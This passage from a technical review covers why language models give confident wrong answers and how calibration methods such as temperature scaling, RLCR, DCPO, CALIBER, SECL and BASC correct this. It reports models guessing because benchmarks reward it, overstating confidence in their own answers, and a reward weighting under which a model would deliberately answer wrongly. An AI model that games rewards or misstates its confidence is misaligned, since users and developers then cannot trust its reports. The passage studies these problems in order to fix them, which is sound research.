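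The best experimental evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to name a broad category, such as an animal's order, using only some of the subtypes in each category. They then tested the networks on normal-looking photographs of the other subtypes, so the species or object was new but the correct label was one the networks had learned. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three of the four datasets and by 7 to 13 points on the fourth, a collection of wildlife photographs called iNaturalist. Mean confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four.

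To check whether any loss of accuracy would have had this effect, the researchers damaged the familiar images with blur, noise and other distortions until accuracy fell by the same amount. These are the results for one network, ResNet-50, in percentage points:

| Images | Accuracy lost | Confidence lost on new subtypes | Confidence lost on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 30 | 10.8 | 18.6 |
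| Living things, 17 categories | 32 | 8.9 | 19.0 |
| Man-made objects, 26 categories | 39 | 16.2 | 23.1 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 13 | 3.8 | 8.3 |

Confidence fell too little in both cases, but visible damage lowered it much more than new subtypes did. This may be because a network that only has to name the broad category learns to treat its subtypes alike and discards the details that would reveal a new one. When Su and colleagues measured how far each image lay from familiar ones in the network's internal features, images of new subtypes were slightly closer than images of familiar subtypes.

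Variety in the training data improved calibration on new subtypes. The network was trained on 117 subtypes of dog and stayed well calibrated on new ones, while it was most overconfident in categories with few subtypes. In a separate test, the researchers raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four and kept the number of training images per category fixed. Expected calibration error (ECE) on new subtypes rose by 31 points with one training subtype and by 23 with four.

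Nobody has shown the same effect in language models, and Su and colleagues list it as an open question. The effect may be weaker in them because they learn from much broader data. On ImageNet, ECE rose by 12.8 points instead of 19.2 when training started from a network with broader earlier training. However, language models use the same arithmetic in the output layer.

A tester can check for this cause in a language model by comparing two shifts that lower accuracy by the same amount. One should be visible in the text, such as typos, and the other should leave the text looking ordinary, such as questions about a product that the reference tests did not include. If confidence falls much more with the typos, the model is probably reacting to how the input looks and missing the change in content. The test works best with token probabilities, because the confidence a model states in words may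 not follow the scores in its output layer.

### Facts the training data cannot teach

The boundary arithmetic explains how a wrong answer can get a high score, but not why the model gives a wrong answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace many errors to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. They prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true.

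Their proof compares generating a response with the simpler task of judging whether a response is valid. Imagine a test set in which half the responses are true ones from the training distribution and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can act as a judge on this set by accepting a response if its probability is above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors). The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower limit:

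error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (number of valid responses ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

If a model can't tell a person's real birthday from 364 wrong dates, it must also generate wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the responses the judge accepts and the probability that the training data gives them. Kalai and colleagues treat a small δ as a weak form of calibration and show that pretraining tends to produce it. Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy, but this form concerns how often responses occur in text.

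A second theorem applies this to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. It assumes that:

- each question has one right answer, picked at random and independently of all other answers, and only one way to write it;
- the training data contain no errors, though they may contain "I don't know", which counts as a valid response;
- users' questions follow the same distribution as the questions in the training data.

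The theorem uses the *singleton rate*, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Suppose the training data contain 100 million examples about birthdays, the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero. The lower limit on the error rate is then 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, or 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be 0.90, which would make the lower limit negative and therefore uninformative.

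The singleton rate estimates how much is missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds and 50 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. Similarly, facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how often users will ask about facts that never appear in it. The model may well remember the facts it saw once, but its unavoidable errors are mainly on facts it never saw.

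In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations in which errors rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once in training. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, which worsened the model's calibration but in some cases halved its errors. The theorem allows for this because greater miscalibration (δ) lowers the minimum error rate.

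Rarity in the training data does not explain every invented fact. Language models have often made up academic references, even though a published work usually appears in many places, including its author's web page and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model may represent some facts poorly even when the training data repeat them.

The theorem assumes that users' questions resemble the training data, so applying it to changed conditions requires an inference. If a hospital starts asking a model about rare diseases, more of its questions will probably concern facts that the training data lack, and errors should rise. Kalai and colleagues remark that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails, but they don't prove it. Rarity also can't explain the wrong answers about the Pope, since the training data must have named Francis as pope many times.

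The theorem also does not predict high confidence scores. A model that has learned only that a birthday is a date should give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Its answer will look just like one about a birthday it has learned, so a reader gets no warning. But the token probability will be very low, and five samples will probably give five different dates, so a developer who collects either signal can catch the error.

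Missing knowledge is a likely cause if errors cluster on rarely mentioned facts, the model's answers vary between samples, and it answers correctly when given a document containing the fact.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that lacks a fact could say so. Whether it should depends on how its developers score the answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with a probability p of being right earns, on average,

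p − (1 − p) × L

Setting the penalty for a wrong answer to L = t ÷ (1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold t. The average score is then positive when p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer must lose 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right then averages 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, and one that is 70% likely averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points.

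Scoring by plain accuracy sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0. A wrong answer loses no points, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives little. Developers choose training data, methods and models partly by their results on such benchmarks, which favours models that guess. A hospital would want a model to answer only when it is at least 90% confident, so using one of these models there is itself a shift, even if the questions stay the same.

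Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring rule can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

When the researchers told both models that only right answers would count and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, answering 21.8% of questions correctly against 20.2%. GPT-5-mini now answered nearly every question. Its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, so only about 9% of its extra answers were right, compared with about 43% of its answers under the original instructions. The questions it had declined were therefore mostly ones it would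 have got wrong, which shows that it had a usable signal of its own uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues call a question with its scoring rule stated in the prompt an *open rubric*. They tested whether open rubrics would remove the reward for guessing, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a simple check against errors. For the check, the model generated two answers, compared them, and declined to answer if they disagreed. Each cell shows the average score per question without the check and then with it:

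| | No penalty, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | 1-point penalty, rule not stated | 1-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

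Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared about the leaderboard would have left it out. With the rule stated, the check never lowered a score, partly because of the study's design. When the stated rule had no penalty, the researchers changed the check so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined.

The first and second figures in the penalty columns also show that stating the 1-point penalty raised all four models' scores even without the check. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

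The experiment shows that scoring can discourage a useful safeguard, but not how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks, because it did not involve training models under different scoring rules. A tester can check a given system by stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt and seeing what changes. If the model declines far more often, and mostly on questions it would have got wrong, the scoring it learned from is a likely cause of its guessing. If right and wrong answers fall in equal proportion, the model probably cannot tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

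### How later training inflates confidence

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and hold conversations. This post-training usually includes *instruction tuning* on example answers and *reinforcement learning*, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. The reward may reflect people's preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics, whether the answer is right.

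Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six openly available models before and after this stage. They used multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU and took each model's token probabilities for the four options as its confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and the ECE by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the ECE. The effect varied greatly between models:

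| | ECE before post-training | ECE after, plain text | ECE after, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Rewarding right answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose that, on a certain kind of question, the available evidence points to answer A, which is right 60% of the time, and answer B is right the other 40%. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. If the model picks answers in that proportion, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always picks A, it is right 60% of the time and gets more reward. Training on that reward pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Repeated samples also start to agree, so consistency sampling no longer reveals the uncertainty.

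That derivation shows what the incentive encourages, but there is less direct evidence for the effect of right-or-wrong rewards than for the effect of post-training as a whole. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared models before and after all of post-training, so their results can't separate the effect of these rewards from that of instruction tuning or preference training. They also cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that the models that score responses during preference training often favour confident wording whether or not the answer is right.

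In the earlier tests by Michael and colleagues, however, models trained to reason at length adjusted their stated confidence to difficulty much better than ordinary chat models did. Developers commonly train reasoning models with rewards for right answers, so such rewards evidently don't make every kind of confidence unreliable. The arithmetic applies to token probabilities and repeated samples, and a model may still state a lower confidence when asked. Developers can also add a calibration term to the reward.

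### Confidence in a model's own answers

The chat format has a second effect, which appears when a user asks a model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked for their confidence in it. They presented each answer once as the model's own earlier reply and once as part of the user's message. They tested all four options of every question this way and measured confidence as the probability of the word "true", as a percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

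All six models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for the percentage and 27 for the verbal scale. The paper's headline figure of up to 26% is the average for the verbal scale, on which individual models ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 points for Qwen3 30B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. The six models also showed it on mathematics problems and on questions without answer options.

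The models were overconfident in answers that came from the user, and became more so when the answers appeared to be their own. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged between 135% and 243% for the user's answers, and between 198% and 315% for answers that appeared to be the model's own.

The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. But the two versions of the prompt also differed in wording, such as "your answer" instead of "the answer", which may account for some of the gap. In the main experiment, the researchers also attributed every option to the model, including options it would not have chosen.

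Anyone with chat access can run this check by pasting the model's answer into a new conversation as their own suggestion and asking for a confidence figure. A large drop means the original figure was inflated because the model was rating its own answer. The new figure may still be wrong, as the totals above 100% show.

Ownership bias and post-training raise a model's confidence in all conditions, not only after a shift. High accuracy can hide this. A model that is 90% confident in everything and right 88% of the time under its reference conditions looks well calibrated. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 60%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 2 points to 30, even though its confidence hasn't changed.

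### Familiar names

Some researchers look for causes in the model's internal computations. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the company's researchers studied features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found a group of features that is active by default and leads the model to reply that it can't answer. When a question mentions something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress this default. The default stays on for an unknown name, such as Michael Batkin, and the model declines to answer.

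The researchers confirmed the mechanism by switching on the "known answer" features or suppressing the "can't answer" ones. In both cases, the model consistently answered that Michael Batkin plays chess. The same thing can happen without intervention if the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The familiar name switches off the default reply, and the model then makes up an answer.

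This mechanism could explain many silent failures after a shift, because a name can stay familiar while the facts about it change. The word "Pope" was still familiar after Francis died, so a mechanism of this kind would not have made a model decline to answer questions about the pope. This is an extrapolation, since Anthropic did not test changed facts. The evidence is also limited to short prompts, and the researchers warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and may introduce artefacts.

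There are signs of a similar mechanism in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. According to a forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, Ferrando and colleagues found corresponding features in the model using questions in English. The post's own analysis found features of this kind shared between languages. It also reports a confident error in Arabic, where the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, so recognising a famous name in another language evidently doesn't guarantee recalling the right fact about it.

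A tester can check for this cause by asking a model about invented names, real but obscure names, and famous names combined with obscure or recently changed facts. If the model declines to answer about the invented names but gives confident wrong answers about the famous ones, its willingness to answer probably depends on the name and not on the fact.

### Facts the model has but does not use

Sometimes a model has learned the facts and still gets the answer wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both people and one fact that ruled out one of them, and the model had to choose the right person without searching the web. The researchers also asked two separate questions to check whether the model knew the deciding fact about each person.

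The study tested models from four companies at lower and higher levels of reasoning. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and in 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, six of the eight set-ups made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

The shares of 36% to 80% need some care, because the models answered both separate questions correctly most of the time. The error rates in each group are more informative:

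| | Errors when both facts were known | Errors when at least one was not | Share of all errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, less reasoning | 2.0% | 19.0% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, more reasoning | 6.3% | 37.2% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, more reasoning | 2.6% | 28.9% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 34.5% | 41.3% | 55% |

For the first three, a missing fact made an error about six to eleven times as likely, but for DeepSeek without reasoning, knowing the facts hardly helped. More reasoning sharply reduced errors for Claude and DeepSeek but made little difference for GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

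Hu, Tong and colleagues attribute these errors to shortcuts. A strong association from pretraining, such as the link between Einstein and special relativity, can outweigh a detail in the question, such as the word "not". They found the same kind of error in a set of 500 everyday choices, with error rates ranging from 3.6% to 36.4%. For example, when a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there.

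In their mathematical model, the shortcuts result from how often associations occur in the training data. The model relies on the strong assumption that the details of the question don't change which of the two competing associations is more plausible. The researchers also had no access to the training data, so they could not count the associations. They did rule out the simpler explanation that language models are just more likely to output famous names, because errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

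The study did not measure the commercial models' confidence. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, three uncertainty scores separated right from wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58. This suggests that a developer would miss many of these errors even after sampling several answers.

A tester can find such errors by listing the facts each wrong answer depended on and asking the model about each fact in a new conversation. Supplying a document is not enough to identify the cause, because it corrects errors from missing facts and also, as the scientists' profiles did, many errors from facts the model has but doesn't use.

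### Where the explanations compete and where they add up

The boundary arithmetic implies that a confidence score contains no measure of familiarity, yet Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly responded to familiar names. These can both be true because the familiarity signal affects whether the model answers at all, while the output scores determine which answer it gives. But the two mechanisms predict different errors. A model with a working familiarity signal should decline questions about invented things, and its silent failures should be mostly about familiar ones. Apple's small model doesn't fit this pattern, since it confidently made up answers to most questions with a false premise. Either it has no such signal or the signal has little effect on its answers.

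A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or because it has the fact but doesn't use it. Better search helps when the fact is missing. When the model already has the fact, an instruction to identify the deciding detail before answering may take fewer resources, although Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest this only as a direction for future work. They found both causes in every model they tested, so the useful question is usually how many errors each one accounts for.

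The scoring and missing-signal explanations differ on whether a model could avoid confident errors if it were given the right incentive. GPT-5-mini's well-chosen refusals support the view that some models can detect many of their likely errors and that the wrong incentives suppress this ability. But all four larger models scored below zero under high penalties, which suggests that stating the right incentive in a prompt is not enough.

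Other causes add up, for example when a model gets an obscure person's birthday wrong. Pretraining gives the model no information about the date, so its probability is spread over many dates. Accuracy scoring doesn't reward answering "I don't know", which removes the warning a user would notice. Rewards for right answers can then concentrate the probability on one date, which removes the warning a developer would get from token probabilities or repeated samples. Finally, if the user asks for a confidence estimate, ownership bias raises it. This sequence combines results from different models, and nobody has traced one error through all of it. If this sequence is right, removing a single cause may bring back only one of the warnings.

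Some confident errors come from the system around the model. This may have happened in the radiology study, where samples shared reports produced by agentic retrieval. A tester can check by generating a new report for each sample. If the answers start to disagree, the shared report caused the earlier agreement, and retraining the model would not have fixed the problem.

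## Correcting confidence before release

Once tests have shown how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, developers can try to correct the confidence. The easiest method rescales the model's existing confidence using a set of labelled answers. Training the model to state its confidence accurately takes far more work, because it requires thousands of labelled questions and changes the model itself. Other methods avoid labelling by using the model's own assessments of its answers in place of an answer key. Most of these methods lower the expected calibration error (ECE) under reference conditions, but they differ in how much of the improvement remains after a shift.

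### Rescaling with one constant

*Temperature scaling* divides all the model's output scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. If option i has the score zᵢ, then

P(option i) = e^(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ ÷ T)

A temperature T above 1 evens out the probabilities and lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Developers choose the T that makes the right answers in a labelled set as probable as possible. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) distinguishes this fitted temperature from the sampling temperature that users set by hand to make text more or less varied.

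Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions under its reference conditions, each time giving its answer a score of 2 and the other answer a score of 0. Its confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2)) = 88%, but only 73 answers are right. Setting the temperature T to 2 halves the gap between the scores and lowers the confidence to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1)) = 73%, which matches the accuracy.

Conditions then change, and accuracy falls to 60%. The scores stay the same, so the rescaled confidence is still 73%. Lowering it to 60% would require a T of about 4.9, and developers would need labelled answers from the new conditions to find that value. If accuracy fell below 50%, no value of T could lower confidence enough to match it, because confidence in the higher-scoring of two options never drops below 50%.

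Temperature scaling also can't improve how answers to yes-or-no questions rank by confidence. If d is the gap between the two options' scores, confidence is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d ÷ T)), so a larger gap gives a higher confidence at every temperature T. A wrong answer that outranked a right one before the correction still outranks it afterwards, and the AUROC stays the same. With more than two options, temperature scaling can change the order of two questions, because confidence also depends on how many rival options there are, but it can't change the order of the options within a question. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a single constant can only flatten or sharpen the preferences a model already has.

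Developers sometimes give more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the new inputs. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), this can work for covariate shift, provided the labelled set already covers the kinds of input in the new conditions. For example, if the labelled questions are all in English, no weighting can make them represent questions in Yoruba.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well temperature scaling carries over to new data and compared it with their own training method, CALM. CALM uses a separate scale and shift for each token in the vocabulary, whereas temperature scaling uses one constant. It adjusts these scales and shifts, without labels, to spread the model's predictions on held-out questions as evenly as possible. At the same time, it trains the model's weights to fit labelled answers,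 which keeps the predictions from becoming uniform.

The researchers tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions. In the matched condition, the data for the correction came from the same collection of exams. In the shifted condition, they came from a general set of instructions and answers. The table shows the ECE:

| | Uncorrected | Temperature, matched | CALM, matched | Temperature, shifted | CALM, shifted |
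|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.253 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

Temperature scaling beat CALM on every model on matched data, with a fraction of the computation. On shifted data, it left Llama and Vicuna worse calibrated than they were without correction, though it still beat CALM on OLMo.

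CALM improved the calibration of all four models under the shift, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Spreading out the predictions also helps calibration only if the model is overconfident. In the translation tests described earlier, Llama 3 was mostly underconfident outside English, so the same correction would presumably have made its calibration worse there.

### Rewarding honest confidence

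Developers can also train the confidence that a model states in words. Ordinary reinforcement learning pays only for right answers and so encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for badly stated confidence, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model answers, then states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

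reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a stated confidence of 90%, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one costs 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% costs only 0.01.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model earns on average

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. Its average reward is then p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

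In the earlier example, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Answering A with a stated confidence of 60% earns an average reward of 0.36, and answering B with 40% earns 0.16. Answering A with 95% earns 0.36 − 0.35² ≈ 0.24. The model should always answer A, as under ordinary rewards, but it now earns more by reporting that A is uncertain than by overstating its confidence.

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters. If the penalty counts double, an honest answer earns p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. The model would then earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0.

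Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, observed this in a model with 3 billion parameters. They used a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some paragraphs removed. Doubling the penalty cut accuracy from 20.3% to 9.6% on the hard questions, and to almost zero on one set of maths problems. With the RLCR weighting, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of ordinary training at every level of difficulty.

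Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with some paragraphs removed. The model's accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with ordinary rewards, but RLCR reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Most of the calibration gain came from the reward. When the researchers instead told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only to 0.34.

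### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together makes the two goals conflict. Their proof is about gradients, the directions in which small changes to the model's weights most improve each goal. It treats the model's confidence on a question as an average over all the responses it might give, and assumes that confident responses are right more often than unsure ones. A training step that makes right responses more likely therefore also makes confident responses more likely, which raises average confidence. But if the model is already overconfident, average confidence has to fall for calibration to improve.

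This proof and the RLCR derivation can both be right, because the derivation shows where the reward is highest, while the proof describes one update to a model that is still overconfident. When two gradients partly oppose each other, some directions usually still improve both goals, so the conflict may slow training without forcing a trade-off.

To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues apply separate rewards to separate parts of the output. In their method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), the reward for a right answer affects only the tokens of the reasoning and the answer, and the reward for calibration affects only the tokens of the confidence figure. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems and report these averages over five test sets:

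| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Ordinary rewards, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR's accuracy was 3.9 points below the ordinarily trained model's when that model's confidence came from token probabilities, but only 0.9 points below when that model also had to state a confidence. RLCR lost the most accuracy on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, RLCR scored 32.8% and DCPO 41.6%, but both scored 90.2% on the easier MATH-500 set. RLCR also lost about 5 points on one of three programming benchmarks, where DCPO lost less than 1.

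*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards under one training procedure. On maths problems like those in training, models trained with RLCR scored within a point of those trained with ordinary rewards, at both 7 and 30 billion parameters. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the larger model scored 42.8% with RLCR and 59.9% with ordinary rewards. The studies together don't establish that calibration must reduce accuracy, but anyone using RLCR should check accuracy on hard and unfamiliar questions.

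DCPO has its own theoretical weakness. It penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. Tan and colleagues point out that stating the true probability of being right doesn't necessarily minimise the average penalty. Suppose 60% of attempts are right, the model can't distinguish them from the wrong ones, and the target weights both parts equally. The target is then 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Stating 0.8 gives an average penalty of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, while stating the true 0.6 gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24. The low ECE in the experiments suggests that this incentive to misstate confidence did little harm there.

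### Results outside the training data

The improvement from RLCR shrank on unfamiliar questions. After training on HotpotQA, the model had an average ECE of 0.21 on six other datasets, seven times its ECE on HotpotQA. This was still well below the 0.46 of the model trained with ordinary rewards and the 0.40 of the model before this training. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers also tended to add up to more than 100%.

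CALIBER asks the model for two confidence figures. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this figure with the share of its attempts that succeeded. After answering, it estimates whether this particular answer is right, and training compares that figure with the result. Finlay and colleagues trained only on maths problems with numerical answers, then tested the second figure on GPQA, on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and on the obscure facts of SimpleQA. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter model:

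| | Accuracy, CALIBER | ECE, ordinary rewards | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, as in training | 81.7% | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.80 |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.67 |

On GPQA, calibration carried over almost completely. Matching each figure to the right target seems to have helped, because swapping the two targets raised the ECE there to 0.143. On SimpleQA, the model was right about one time in 20, and its ECE of 0.399 is consistent with an average stated confidence of around 45%. That is far too high, though much better than the near-certainty that ordinary rewards produced.

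Good calibration can carry over without good discrimination. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.093 but an AUROC of 0.585, not far above chance.

### Correction without labels

Labelled answers are scarce after a shift, which makes methods that need none attractive. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, have a model correct its stated confidence with a second judgement of its own. Their method, SECL, works in four steps:

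1. The system monitors how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. If this level changes markedly, it treats the change as a sign of a shift and starts a training burst of 50 questions.
2. For each question in the burst, it asks the original model whether its answer is true or false, and asks the same about several alternative answers. Comparing the probabilities of "true" offsets the model's tendency to affirm whatever it reads.
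3. If this self-check and the stated confidence differ by more than one 10-point band, the system trains the model to state a figure slightly closer to the self-check.
4. The small changes accumulate, and training stops at the end of the burst.

If the model states 90% and the self-check gives 30%, the difference is 60 points. SECL caps the difference at 15 points and subtracts half of that from the stated confidence, so the new target is 82.5%. Small steps limit the damage when the self-check is wrong.

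The researchers ran four small models through 2,000 questions on maths, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions, one subject after another. SECL trained on only 6% to 26% of them:

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
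| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Calibration improved in every model, but discrimination worsened in three of them. When the researchers reversed the order of the subjects, the reductions in ECE were smaller, from 16% to 60%. The method also relied partly on labels. The researchers chose one setting of the self-check for each model in exploratory runs, and the chosen values are the ones with the lowest ECE, which requires an answer key to calculate.

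SECL depends on the self-check being better calibrated than the stated confidence. In Qwen 2.5 3B, another small model, the self-check was not better calibrated, and SECL brought no improvement. Replacing the self-check with agreement among ten samples raised the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B to 0.432, far worse than with no correction. SECL may also miss a shift that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, as a change in the facts might. Because SECL keeps altering the model during use, users soon get a different version from the one that was tested.

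*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) presents BASC, a method that uses agreement between answers with less computation. The model answers each question in an unlabelled set twice, and BASC records only whether the two answers agree. One such result is weak evidence about a single question, but results from hundreds of questions show how often answers with a given internal signal are repeated. BASC fits a curve to this relation and uses it to convert the signal into a confidence score, so the model has to answer each new question only once.

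Across nine reasoning models and five sets of questions, BASC had an average ECE of 0.08, against 0.20 for token probabilities. The researchers then fitted it under one set of conditions and tested it under another:

| ECE | Token probability | BASC |
|---|---|---|
| New group of languages | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| New set of maths problems | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| New set of factual questions | 0.29 | 0.16 |

These results are for the version of BASC that first learns a score from the model's internal activations. A simpler version, which only rescales the token probabilities, did better without a shift but had an ECE of 0.14 on the new maths problems, worse than the raw probabilities.

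BASC comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only that its score will approach the rate at which the model repeats its answers. The researchers split the calibration error into two parts:

gap between confidence and accuracy ≤ gap between confidence and agreement + gap between agreement and accuracy

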